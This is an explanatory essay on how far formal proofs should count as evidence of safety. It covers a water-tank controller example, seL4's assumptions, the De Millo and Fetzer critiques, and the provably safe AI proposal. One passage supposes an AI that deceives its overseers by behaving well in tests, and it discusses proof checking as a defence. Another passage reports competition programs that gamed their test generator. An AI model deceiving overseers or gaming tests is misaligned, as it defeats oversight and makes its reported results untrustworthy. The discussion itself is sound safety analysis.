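# How much a formal proof should count as evidence of safety

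## What a safety proof establishes and what it leaves on trust

Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking the steps, that a mathematical description of a system meets a specification. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. Engineers use formal verification on operating systems, pump and burner controllers, and numerical software, mostly where a failure would be dangerous or expensive.

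A proof is either valid or invalid, but it concerns a description of a system, and anyone deciding whether to run a plant on verified software has to rely on the physical system. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, named two obstacles to using the proof as evidence about that system. First, the claim to have proved the absence of errors needs many caveats about the fidelity of the model, the truth of the assumptions and the soundness of the deduction. Second, safety targets for whole systems are usually probabilities, such as a maximum number of severe failures in a fleet's lifetime, whereas a theorem about a program normally has no probability in it. Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how much a proof should count despite these obstacles.

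### A tank, a valve and a theorem

For example, a water tank might have an inlet valve, a level sensor, and a small computer called the controller. Several times a second, the controller reads the sensor, runs its program once, and sends the resulting command to the valve. The program has a single rule.

```
if reading > 90 then valve := closed else valve := open
```

The theorem, in words, is that in every cycle in which the sensor reads above 90 percent, the program commands the inlet valve to close. Write $s_k$ for the reading in cycle $k$ and $v_k$ for the command at the end of that cycle, and it becomes one line of logic:

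$$\forall k:\quad s_k > 90 \;\rightarrow\; v_k = \text{closed}$$

The *model* is the mathematical description this line refers to. Here it is an endless sequence of cycles. In each cycle, $s_k$ may take any value from 0 to 100, and the program's rule then determines $v_k$. Because the model allows any sequence of readings in that range, a proof covers all of them, including sequences that no tester would think of.

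The proof considers one arbitrary cycle, so the theorem holds for every cycle. If the reading is above 90, the first branch runs and sets the command to closed, and nothing later in the cycle changes it. If the reading is 90 or below, the theorem places no requirement on the command. A program with memory, such as a timer, would need a proof by induction from each cycle to the next.

To have a machine check this, an engineer writes it in a *proof assistant*, a program for building formal proofs. The program's *kernel* decides whether to accept a proof by checking that each step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) explains that applying such a rule means manipulating symbols without any need for insight, so the kernel can be tiny compared with the proofs it checks. The rest of the proof assistant may use any method to search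 for a proof, since the kernel checks whatever the search produces.

The *assumptions* of a proof are the statements about hardware, environment and users that it takes as given. In the tank example, one assumption is that the controller keeps repeating its cycle. The *trusted base* is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for it to apply to the real system. This includes the kernel, the computer that ran the kernel, and the match between the model and the equipment installed on the tank.

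*ESBMC-GraphPLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) verified a close relative of this program, a pump controller published as an example for an industrial control board. One of its requirements reads "Pump must not run when tank is full". The formula given to the verification tool is slightly different. It requires the pump to be off whenever the high-level sensor is on, and it has no term for the water itself. The tool took 50 milliseconds to prove the formula for any number of cycles and all 64 combinations of the controller's six inputs.

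### From the theorem to a tank that does not overflow

The owner of the tank wants the water to stay below the rim. That is a statement about the water level, and it follows from the theorem only with some help. Suppose that the sensor is never off by more than $e$ percent, that a cycle lasts at most $T$ seconds, that the inflow stops within $d$ seconds of the command to close, and that the inflow raises the level by at most $r$ percent per second. Once the true level passes $90 + e$, every reading is above 90, so the command comes within $T$ seconds and the inflow ends at most $d$ seconds later. The level can therefore never exceed

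$$90 + e + r\,(T + d).$$

With a sensor error of 2 percent, a cycle of 0.1 seconds, a valve that takes 5 seconds and an inflow of 1 percent per second, the highest possible level is 97.1 percent. If the valve stiffens and takes 12 seconds, the bound rises to 104.1 percent, so the tank can overflow even though the theorem about the program is still true.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides what an owner needs to know into four claims: that the requirements match the customer's intent, that the assumptions describe the world correctly, that the specification satisfies the requirements given the assumptions, and that the implementation satisfies the specification given the assumptions. The tank theorem belongs to the fourth claim. The arithmetic about overflow belongs to the third, and an engineer could formalise and prove that too. Proof cannot settle the first two,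 because they compare a written description with what a person wants or with the physical world. Engineers call checking the first two claims validation and checking the last two verification.

A model can include much more of the world. In the water tank of *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), the level $x$ is a variable that changes continuously with the flow. Every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the controller chooses a flow no greater than $(M - x)/\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the maximum level, so the water cannot rise past $M$ before the next choice. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) treats a tank's alarm and overflow levels as unknowns and derives conditions on them under which the water stays below the overflow level. Such conditions can be used to check whether 90 is a sensible number. The mine pump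 specification in *Formalizing Timing Diagram Requirements in Discrete Duration Calulus* (2017) includes the sensor's reliability as an explicit formula: whenever the water is dangerous, the high-water signal is on.

This is progress because a reader can now see what the tank's safety depends on. But the proof still assumes that the premise about the sensor is true, so somebody has to inspect the sensor.

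### Four places where doubt enters

The original theorem leaves at least five questions open: whether 90 is the right limit, whether the sensor reads correctly, whether the valve closes in time, whether the compiler preserves the program's meaning when it translates source code into machine instructions, and whether the proof checker is sound. These questions call for different remedies, and it helps to sort them by the source of the doubt.

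Whether 90 is the right limit is a question about the requirements, and so is whether they leave anything out. A program that keeps the valve shut forever satisfies the tank theorem, but it is dangerous if the tank feeds a sprinkler system. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator whose specification requires only a value between 0 and 1. A function that returns the same number in that range every time meets it. In Rushby's view, wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he places them outside the responsibility of formal verification. The verified programs he has in mind are small safety monitors that take their requirements straight from the safety argument for the whole system, so a mistake in those requirements discredits far more than the software. That division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't protect people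 near the tank when the requirements are wrong.

*Formalisation* is the step from what people meant to what the symbols denote. The engineer was thinking of the water but wrote $s_k$, a sensor reading, which matches the water only while the sensor works. Formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* puts it, and the reference manual of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, gives the same warning. The description of the program can also be wrong, not just that of the goal. An earlier version of the tool that Dantas and colleagues used accepted controller diagrams in a common graphical format but failed to translate their logic. The resulting model was empty and its pump never ran, so the tool reported that the pump was safe. Logicians call such a proof vacuous. It is valid but provides no information about the actual controller.

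There is also *coverage*, which concerns the parts of the real system that the model omits, such as the valve's closing time. If the proof is about source code, the compiler is omitted too. *Trust*, a guide to what users of Lean rely on, points out that a theorem about a program requires trust in the kernel, and that confidence in the running executable also requires trust in the compiler.

Leaving something out of a model can make a proved property false of the real system. In *ESBMC-GraphPLC*, Dantas and colleagues reported a proof that a stairwell light is never on unless its motion sensor or manual switch is active. In the real controller, a timer keeps the light on for 20 seconds after the motion sensor switches it on. Their model left out this delay, and they argued that the omission could only make the model more permissive than the real controller, so the proof would carry over. When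 Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) modelled the timer properly in *ESBMC-PLC*, they refuted the same property of the same controller, because the light is still on one cycle after the motion sensor's pulse, as it is meant to be. The proof had been checked by machine, but the informal argument that the model was good enough was wrong. Their newer tool rejects most diagrams that it cannot model exactly, and they prove that its translation is faithful under eight stated hypotheses.

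seL4 is a verified microkernel (the innermost layer of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take on trust about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that writes directly to memory. On some processors the compiler need not be trusted, because an automatic tool proves that its output matches the source code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes a separate timing analysis that put upper bounds on how long the system's operations take. The developers object to reading such a list of assumptions as an admission of weakness, because the proof leaves a sceptic with a few specific items to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code.

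Finally, users must trust the *tools*. A proof checker is a program, and it may contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of something false. Lean's strictest check passes the same proof through several independently written kernels, but according to the manual, users must still trust that the logic is sound and that the kernels don't all share a bug, among other things. Automatic solvers require more trust than proof assistants with small kernels. The seL4 developers concede this about Z3, one of the solvers they use for the step from source code to machine code, and the pump proof above also depended on Z3. Even so, the seL4 developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, and Rushby likewise considers flaws in the tools a much smaller concern than errors of formalisation and gaps in coverage.

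### Chance in the world and uncertainty about it

Decisions about safety usually depend on how often a system fails. For a system that acts only when called on, the natural measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand in real use. For the tank, a demand occurs when rising water makes it necessary to shut the inlet. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades equipment by a measure of this kind. Its strictest grade corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000, and the standard accepts no stronger claim. The standard's own definition is based on the share of time a safety function is unavailable. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* distinguishes this from the measure needed for software, because a program can be running and still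 respond wrongly.

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still have a probability of failure, because the accuracy of its input can vary from one demand to the next. Suppose that a loose cable makes the sensor report 0. The program will then open the valve every time, which is consistent with the theorem. If the cable is loose on one in 2,000 of the occasions when the water rises, the probability of failure on demand is at least 0.0005.

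That figure describes chance in the world, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. An assessor who has watched the plant for a month does not know the figure, and this ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty. More observation reduces it but does not change the cable. Whether the formula expresses the right requirement is a purely epistemic question, because the answer does not change from one demand to the next. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that it does is therefore reporting a degree of belief.

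The two are easy to confuse because they can give the same number for a single demand. Suppose one system fails at random on 1 percent of demands. An assessor is 99 percent confident that a second system has no flaws, and believes that it will fail every time if it does have one. Each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on its first demand. Over a thousand demands, the first will almost certainly fail at least once, while the second still has a 1 percent chance of failing. A proof about the tank program affects the second kind of belief, which is about whether a flaw exists. It provides no evidence about the cable, but it removes nearly all doubt about whether the program would leave the valve open at some reading above 90.

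### Where the views divide

Suppose a regulator asks two engineers what the tank theorem is worth. One replies that it is as certain as anything in mathematics, and that a bad sensor is a defect in the plant that does not weaken the proof. The other replies that the regulator was asking about the tank, and that a proof that depends on an uninspected sensor deserves no more credit than the sensor does. They disagree about whether doubt about the premises should lower the credit given to the proof.

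People who agree that a proof should earn credit as evidence of safety may still disagree over whether that credit can be expressed as a number. Maintenance records can provide a failure rate for the cable, but no comparable record exists for the judgement that this formula captures what the owner wanted. An assessor who puts the chance of error in that judgement at one in 10,000 has to explain where the figure came from.

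A thousand trial fillings of the real tank would test the sensor, the valve and the compiled program together, all of which the theorem assumes work correctly. But each filling tests only one sequence of readings, while the theorem covers every possible sequence. An owner with a fixed budget has to decide how many trial fillings the proof can replace, if any.

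## The case for treating a proof as conclusive

An engineer can consider the tank theorem as certain as anything in mathematics and still believe the tank could overflow, because the theorem assumes that the sensor works. On this view, the engineer should deal with possible sensor failure by writing down that assumption and having someone inspect the sensor, rather than by lowering confidence in the proof to 97 percent.

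### One argument for every input

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a computer at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so the users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". He argued that the only hope was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

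The British computer scientist Tony Hoare had just demonstrated such reasoning in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), using a program that divides one whole number, $x$, by another, $y$, through repeated subtraction.

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y <= r do (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
```

When the loop stops, $q$ should be the quotient and $r$ the remainder, which means that $x = r + yq$ and $r < y$. The equation holds at the start, when $r = x$ and $q = 0$. Each pass through the loop takes $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$, and because

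$$(r - y) + y\,(1 + q) = r + yq,$$

the equation still holds afterwards. The loop stops only when $r$ is less than $y$. This short argument covers every pair of whole numbers, however large.

Hoare wrote such results as $P\,\{Q\}\,R$, meaning that if $P$ is true before program $Q$ runs, and $Q$ finishes, then $R$ is true afterwards. If $y$ is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop runs forever, but the theorem is still true because it only describes the state when the loop stops. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no way to prove that a program finishes. A single test with $y = 0$ would have revealed the problem. Someone who treats proofs as conclusive can accept all this and still find no fault with the proof. The remedy is to add $y > 0$ as a premise and prove separately that the loop ends, which is easy because $r$ then shrinks on every pass.

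### Stating the premises

Hoare opened his paper by calling programming "an exact science", because anyone can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it in a given environment. He wrote that once people had proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, they could predict the results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

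Hoare treated the quirks of particular machines in the same way. Computers usually store whole numbers only up to some maximum. When a program adds 1 to that maximum, the program may never complete the operation, or the result may stay at the maximum or wrap round to 0. Hoare required any proof that relies on one of these behaviours to list it as a precondition for using the program, so an engineer who moves the program to another machine knows what to check.

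Dijkstra learned the value of such lists from his own mistake. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they let the test $x = y$ succeed even if the two numbers differed in the last stored digit. They meant to help programmers, whose calculations often fluctuate around the right answer. But $a = b$ and $b = c$ no longer implied $a = c$, which made the test almost useless for reasoning about programs. They soon reversed the decision. His advice was to state the properties that a proof requires of the machine, and to require as few as possible.

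In his later note *A position paper on Software Reliability*, Dijkstra objected to the term "software reliability" because it merges what engineers call verification and validation. Mathematics can in principle settle verification but not validation, because people rarely have a formal description of a program's surroundings. He declined to call either more important. If the tank's owner chose the wrong limit, the error is entirely one of validation, and giving the proof less credit would not correct it.

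### An opponent who chooses the input

The case for proof is stronger when someone is trying to make the system fail. Suppose a program fails on some set $F$ of its inputs, and ordinary use produces an input in $F$ with probability $q$. If $q$ is one in a billion and the program receives one input a day, the owner can expect to wait about 2.7 million years for a failure. An attacker who knows one member of $F$ can submit it every day, and the program will fail every day. Making $q$ smaller doesn't protect the owner from this attacker unless $F$ becomes empty. A theorem that the program works correctly on all inputs establishes that $F$ is empty.

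Hoare's *Retrospective* (2009) reports that hackers had done more than accidents to interest industry in proof. After a software error destroyed an Ariane V rocket in 1996, managers called for more testing. Hoare thought this reasonable, because a test that exercised the faulty code would have exposed the error. But hackers, he wrote, exploit flaws "that no reasonable test strategy could ever remove".

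A program's author can also try to game the tests. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an audit of five entries in a programming competition for QR factorisation, a standard matrix calculation. All five passed the twelve scored tests but failed on other inputs from the same generator. Four contained special code that recognised how the generator builds its matrices. A program cannot satisfy a theorem about all inputs by handling twelve of them specially. Its author can still exploit a weak specification, as with the tank program that keeps the valve shut forever.

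One limit of the argument from adversaries is that a bad input can exist without anyone being able to find it. Every system with a secret key has a bad input, which is the key itself when an intruder guesses it, and no theorem can rule out a lucky guess. But when the defender chooses at random from $2^{128}$ equally likely keys and the attacker has no information about the choice, the low probability of a correct guess is enough protection. Low probability doesn't protect against a programming error in the same way, because an attacker may be able to find the error by reading the code.

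The other limit is that attackers can also choose which premise to break. The proof that seL4, the verified microkernel, does not leak secrets assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape. Its developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so an attacker may still learn something from how long operations take. Against an attacker, a low failure rate is no more reassuring for a premise than for a program. A sensor cable that comes loose on one filling in 2,000 will fail on every filling if a saboteur has cut it.

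### From hackers to advanced AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply the argument from adversaries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can eventually surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking. In their proposal, people write the specification, an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it, and secure hardware runs the program only if the proof passes a check. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

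Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving AI systems safe is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms, and computers have finitely many states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. A system might be safe even if nobody has written the proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can manufacture. They therefore regard passing safety evaluations as necessary but not sufficient.

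If a finite system has a complete formal description, the absence of a proof implies that some violation exists, because checking every state would in principle produce one or the other. Dijkstra's multiplier shows how little that may help in practice. A proof may exist that nobody can find, so a failed search for one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. A violation of the specification may also be harmless. *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, points out that the absence of a proof is uninformative when the specification is stricter than necessary, and that a specification that is too lax allows harm despite a proof. The argument therefore supports only the claim that there is no guarantee without a proof, which is much weaker than the claim that every other approach will fail.

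The point about manufactured evidence is more persuasive. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers could behave well during tests and offer plausible explanations of its code, but it could not make a sound checker accept an invalid proof. The overseers can therefore use the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes this arrangement in practice, with AI agents writing every proof and every line of code and no human reviewing either. In the comments on the LessWrong review, Omohundro called mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only two absolute guarantees available. Several commenters replied that nobody knows how to write a specification for something like "refuse to help terrorists spread viruses".

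Tegmark continued to defend the proposal in a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He reported that AI systems had produced both the program and its proof for 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and for 27 percent in Lean. These figures measure how often the AI found a proof, so the low rate in Lean is no reason to doubt a Lean proof that has passed the check.

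Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a more modest case in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on an expert workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists. They rank formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among their priorities. They argue that proofs guarantee certain properties "under all possible conditions" and so remove whole classes of vulnerabilities, whereas patching removes them one at a time. For example, they suggest building a verified network that prevents an AI agent from uploading more than a fixed amount of data. They also state that verification cannot eliminate all risks. Their position is easier to defend than Tegmark and Omohundro's, because engineers already know how to specify a limit on uploads and because it does not make proof the only acceptable protection.

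### A certain inference and an uncertain tank

None of this makes the conclusion about the physical world certain. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be all the premises, including the soundness of the proof checker, and let $S$ be the conclusion that the water never rises above 97.1 percent. Given a valid proof, $S$ can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

$$P(\text{not } S) \;\le\; P(\text{not } A_1) + \dots + P(\text{not } A_n).$$

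Suppose the owner estimates a 1 percent chance that the sensor is less accurate than assumed, a 2 percent chance that the valve is too slow, and a 0.5 percent chance that some other premise on the list is false. Because the inference from premises to conclusion adds no risk, the chance that the water exceeds the limit is at most 3.5 percent, whether or not the premises tend to fail together.

Most defenders of proof accept this. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs, but he described proof as a way to "raise the confidence level" of a program, which treats confidence as a matter of degree. In 2009, Hoare wrote that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification, and that he had been wrong to set proof in opposition to testing. Tegmark comes closest to claiming more. In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe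 AI* (2023), he said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Yet his paper with Omohundro lists as unsolved problems how to bound the error in describing a physical device as a computation and how to get trustworthy readings from sensors that an attacker might hack. They hope for "extremely high confidence" about the state of a physical system.

Both engineers agree that the tank might overflow, but it matters in practice whether they assign the 3.5 percent to the proof or to its premises. If one engineer marks the proof down because the valve may be slow, and the plant's risk assessor then adds the valve's failure rate to the total, they have counted the same doubt twice. The owner also can't tell from a single discounted figure what to repair, but can see from the list of premises that a better valve would remove more than half of the estimated risk. If another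 plant installs the same program with a different sensor, its engineers can keep the proof and need only reassess the premises that have changed.

This method works less well for a doubt that nobody can name. seL4's proofs assume that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the developers justify the assumption by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. They concede that the machine-checked proof doesn't ensure the set is complete, so readers have to trust that they thought of everything. An assessor can add the set's completeness as a premise, but there is no component to inspect to confirm it, and if it is false the whole conclusion is in doubt. The engineer who wants a general discount has a reasonable case here.

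The other distinctive policy of those who treat proof as conclusive is to keep shortening the list of assumptions. In *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2018) set out to remove the compiler from seL4's list by checking its output automatically. This added solvers to the trusted base but was still an improvement, because a compiler error can now invalidate the conclusion only if the checking tools miss it.

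The seL4 developers think that proofs could in theory also remove the assembly code and the start-up code from the list. They expect the list always to include some assumptions about the physical world. For example, if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof no longer guarantees what the kernel will do.

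## The case that program proofs say little about real machines

*Communications of the ACM* published two well-known attacks on program verification, in 1979 and 1988. They need different answers, though people often group them together. The 1979 paper questions whether anyone has good reason to believe a long proof about a program. The 1988 paper accepts that such a proof may be flawless but argues that it cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do.

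### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If the proof survives, others restate it, generalise it, use it and connect it with other fields. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis therefore saw writing down a proof as only one step towards confidence in the theorem. In one case, an American and a Japanese group produced proofs of contradictory results about the same topological object, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. The Japanese group reconsidered its proof only after a third group had reached the American result with a different proof.

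They next argued that proofs about programs cannot go through this process, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, which nobody would read, let alone simplify or reuse. They also held that machines could not replace human readers, since the evidence suggested that fully automated verification was "out of the question". They concluded that verification was "bound to fail" as a way of raising anyone's confidence.

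The paper's abstract makes a milder claim, that verification will not play the key role in software engineering that proof plays in mathematics. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that the paper was about to appear in an anthology of classics, and that a colleague of the editor had accused it of "polemical overreach". That criticism applies more to the body of the paper than to the abstract.

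Two of their other points do not depend on whether anyone reads the proof. First, they argued that a match between a program and its specification is meaningful only if people derived the two independently. Suppose the tank program closes the valve at 95 percent instead of 90, and the engineer responds by changing the specification to 95. The proof will then succeed, but the tank will be no safer. Second, they described what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. They cited the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected users to verify every program. An owner who removes the tank's overflow pipe because of a proof makes the plant more dangerous, even though the proof is no weaker as evidence.

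### What machine checking replaces

The premise about automation has held up least well. De Millo and colleagues relied partly on results showing that some simple statements have impossibly long proofs, and that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in certain theories would have to fill the observable universe. Those results concern the worst case, whereas a proof checker only has to follow a proof that someone has already found. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of large verification projects, reports that the specifications and proofs for seL4 had reached 480,000 lines by 2014. Nobody has to read all the proofs, because the proof assistant's kernel checks them.

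Finding formal proofs has become much faster. Cook estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need 132,800 hours of work to formalise a 166-page mathematics paper from OpenAI. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

De Millo and colleagues considered what would follow if someone built an automatic verifier, and they called trust in it "blind faith". But people can read a checker's kernel if it is small, argue about its logic and run it on thousands of unrelated proofs. The social process then applies to the checker instead of to each proof. Human reading is also less reliable than their argument requires. The paper mentions Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. *Fetzer* (2019), a post on a system-safety mailing list, recalls that the computer scientist Leslie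 Lamport saw the same difference between the two kinds of proof but drew the opposite conclusion. In his view, mathematicians often don't check their proofs well, and the people who use automated provers are the ones doing real proofs.

Verification projects have also developed the kind of community that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible when they wrote that no verification has any necessary connection with any other. Many projects have built on CompCert, a verified C compiler, by reusing its formal definition of what C programs mean. Ringer and colleagues give a smaller example, a verified program that decides whether text matches a pattern. To guard against a mistake in their own definition of "matches", they connected the program to a library about such patterns that other people had already written. Rushby makes the same point about theories of clocks or ordinal numbers, whose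 many users share the work of finding errors.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that programs are discontinuous. Changing a single line can wreck a program, so a proof about one version may not carry over to the next. This is true, and Ringer and colleagues confirm that seemingly unrelated changes can break proofs. But when that happens, the checker rejects the old proof, so the owner has to pay for a new one but is not left with false confidence. Discontinuity is a greater problem for anyone who relies on tests. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

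Even when a machine checks a proof, people still have to ask whether the theorem is the right one to prove. Mathematicians spent almost two hundred years reformulating Euler's formula, which relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid, before its statement settled. The specification of a safety system may have only a handful of readers, and they may find it hard to understand. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of security proofs, mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. The 1979 argument has lost most of its force against the proof of a theorem, but it is still strong when applied to the theorem's statement.

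### Reliable software without proof

De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability instead of perfection, as bridge builders do. Seventeen years later, Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, conceded in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that industry had done roughly that, with success. He recalled earlier warnings that software errors would make large systems unusable or deadly. Professionally written programs were thought to contain one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors, most of them from incorrect radiation doses in cancer treatment.

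Hoare credited software's reliability to strict management, design reviews, testing, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Design reviews resemble the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, since each designer has to convince colleagues. Hoare argued that a good test is mainly a check on the methods that produced the program, so managers should respond to a failure by correcting the methods as well as the code. To explain why fixing bugs works so well, he compared bugs to two populations of mosquitoes, one that bites immediately and one that hardly ever bites. Programmers remove the bugs that cause trouble quickly and can then live with the more numerous ones that rarely do.

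This history shows that ordinary software can become reliable enough without proof, but not that proof adds nothing where the tolerable failure rate is much lower. A count of deaths also depends on how much control engineers had given to software by 1996. The mosquito comparison fails when an attacker looks for the gentle bugs. In a later blog post also titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Regehr observed that formal proof was still not mainstream practice, but that nobody seemed to have a better way to end the cycle of releasing and patching insecure software. Hoare himself gave proof only a small direct role in large-scale programming, and valued formal methods mainly for the concepts they had given engineers.

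### A program as a physical cause

The philosopher James Fetzer did not share the worry about unread proofs. He thought that De Millo and colleagues had confused genuine proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish, and that the social process only decides whether a sketch could be expanded into a proof. His own objection, made by Fetzer (1988) in *Program Verification*, applies even to a complete proof that no one doubts. It has three premises:

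1. Supporters of verification want to guarantee how a program will perform when a computer runs it.
2. Deduction can give conclusive knowledge of abstract objects, such as algorithms, but knowledge of physical systems depends on experience and is always uncertain.
3. A running program is part of a physical system, where it causes things to happen.

No deduction can therefore guarantee how a running program will perform. Fetzer wrote that the success of verification as a "completely reliable method" of guaranteeing this "is not even a theoretical possibility".

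The first premise caused the most anger. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called it a "straw man" and complained that Fetzer cited no one who claimed such certainty. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's account, so it was a straw man only if Hoare's position was one. But Hoare had qualified his claims. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a survey of the dispute, Barwise (1989) quoted Hoare's remark that programming is an exact science without the words "in any given environment". The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point this out. He added that Fetzer had quoted a later passage, in which Hoare called computers mathematical machines, but had left out the words that came next, "all the actual evidence is against them". Hoare is therefore a poor example of the view Fetzer attacked. Fetzer's target was real, though,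 since Tegmark later said he wanted proofs to make harm physically impossible.

The other two premises are harder to reject. Hähnle's *Program and Code* (2022) tries to remove the conflict by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what creates signals in a device. Proofs of programs are then plainly possible, but the distinction settles only what the theorem is about, and the tank's owner still needs to know about the code. The blogger egdaylight complains that researchers still talk about a program when they mean some other representation of it.

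### The reply from applied mathematics

Barwise accepted that a theorem about a model is not a theorem about a machine, and he called the mistake of treating them as the same the "Fallacy of Identification". He denied that the gap made program proofs useless, because all applied mathematics proves things about models, and its results apply to the world to the extent that the models fit. Nobody can prove the fit, but experience can justify trusting it. Three other respondents, Bevier, Smith and Young, argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter. They wrote that denying the usefulness of such models would amount to denying that physical science is possible.

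The comparison with engineering casts doubt on the inference that proofs have little value because they can't guarantee how a real machine will behave. An engineer who calculates the stress in a bridge also reasons about an abstract object. If that made the result worthless as evidence, engineers would have no reason to calculate before they build. De Millo and colleagues themselves wrote that people have fairly high confidence in the classical stress equations because bridges stand.

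Barwise thought models of computers were better than most because people design computers and understand them well. But his argument also relies on the world being "continuous enough" for a nearly correct model to give nearly correct conclusions, and computers can behave discontinuously. If the tank's sensor is off by 2.1 percent instead of 2, the highest possible water level rises by only 0.1 percent, whereas a compiler error that reverses the comparison in the program makes the valve open when the tank is full. Digital circuits reduce the problem by treating a whole range of voltages as the same value, so most small physical variations have no effect, but this doesn't protect against errors in describing what the circuits do.

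Barwise also distinguished a program from the system around it. A model of a whole system has to include its surroundings and its users, with their beliefs, wishes and physical abilities. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. His defence therefore supports proofs about the tank's program much more than it supports claims about the tank's operators.

### "Up to modeling assumptions"

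Murray and van Oorschot quote a 2017 workshop report which stated that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". The words in brackets limit the claim to attacks that the model can represent. Many readers miss such qualifications. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's developers explain that their proofs guarantee no such thing.

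Murray and van Oorschot give an example of a theorem that can be proved from a model but is almost certainly false of the real devices. The manual for a family of ARM processors labels some results "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from moment to moment and from chip to chip. A formal model of these processors represents every such result by the same fixed constant, so someone could use it to prove that a particular instruction always gives the same unknown value. Other researchers had used this model to prove that one process cannot leak information to another. Murray and van Oorschot think that proof is probably unaffected, because the manual forbids unknown values from revealing protected information. A model can thus be accurate enough for one theorem but not for another, and anyone checking this one would have had to study about 7,000 lines of definitions.

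Physical discoveries can also expose a false assumption years after a proof. Proofs about software typically assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a "row-hammer" attack, a program accesses some memory cells so intensively that neighbouring cells change. The theorem remains valid, but nobody could have learned from it that the assumption was false.

### Inconclusive evidence

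Fetzer's argument succeeds against anyone who claims certainty about a machine, but it does not show that a proof provides no evidence, as he later said himself. In his 1989 reply to the ten researchers, he denied having called verification useless. In an online discussion the following year, he wrote that proofs of correctness can provide "only relative, inconclusive evidence" about performance (Fetzer, 1990, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*). He accepted proof as one of several methods for assessing software, but not the main one, and insisted on testing wherever lives are at stake.

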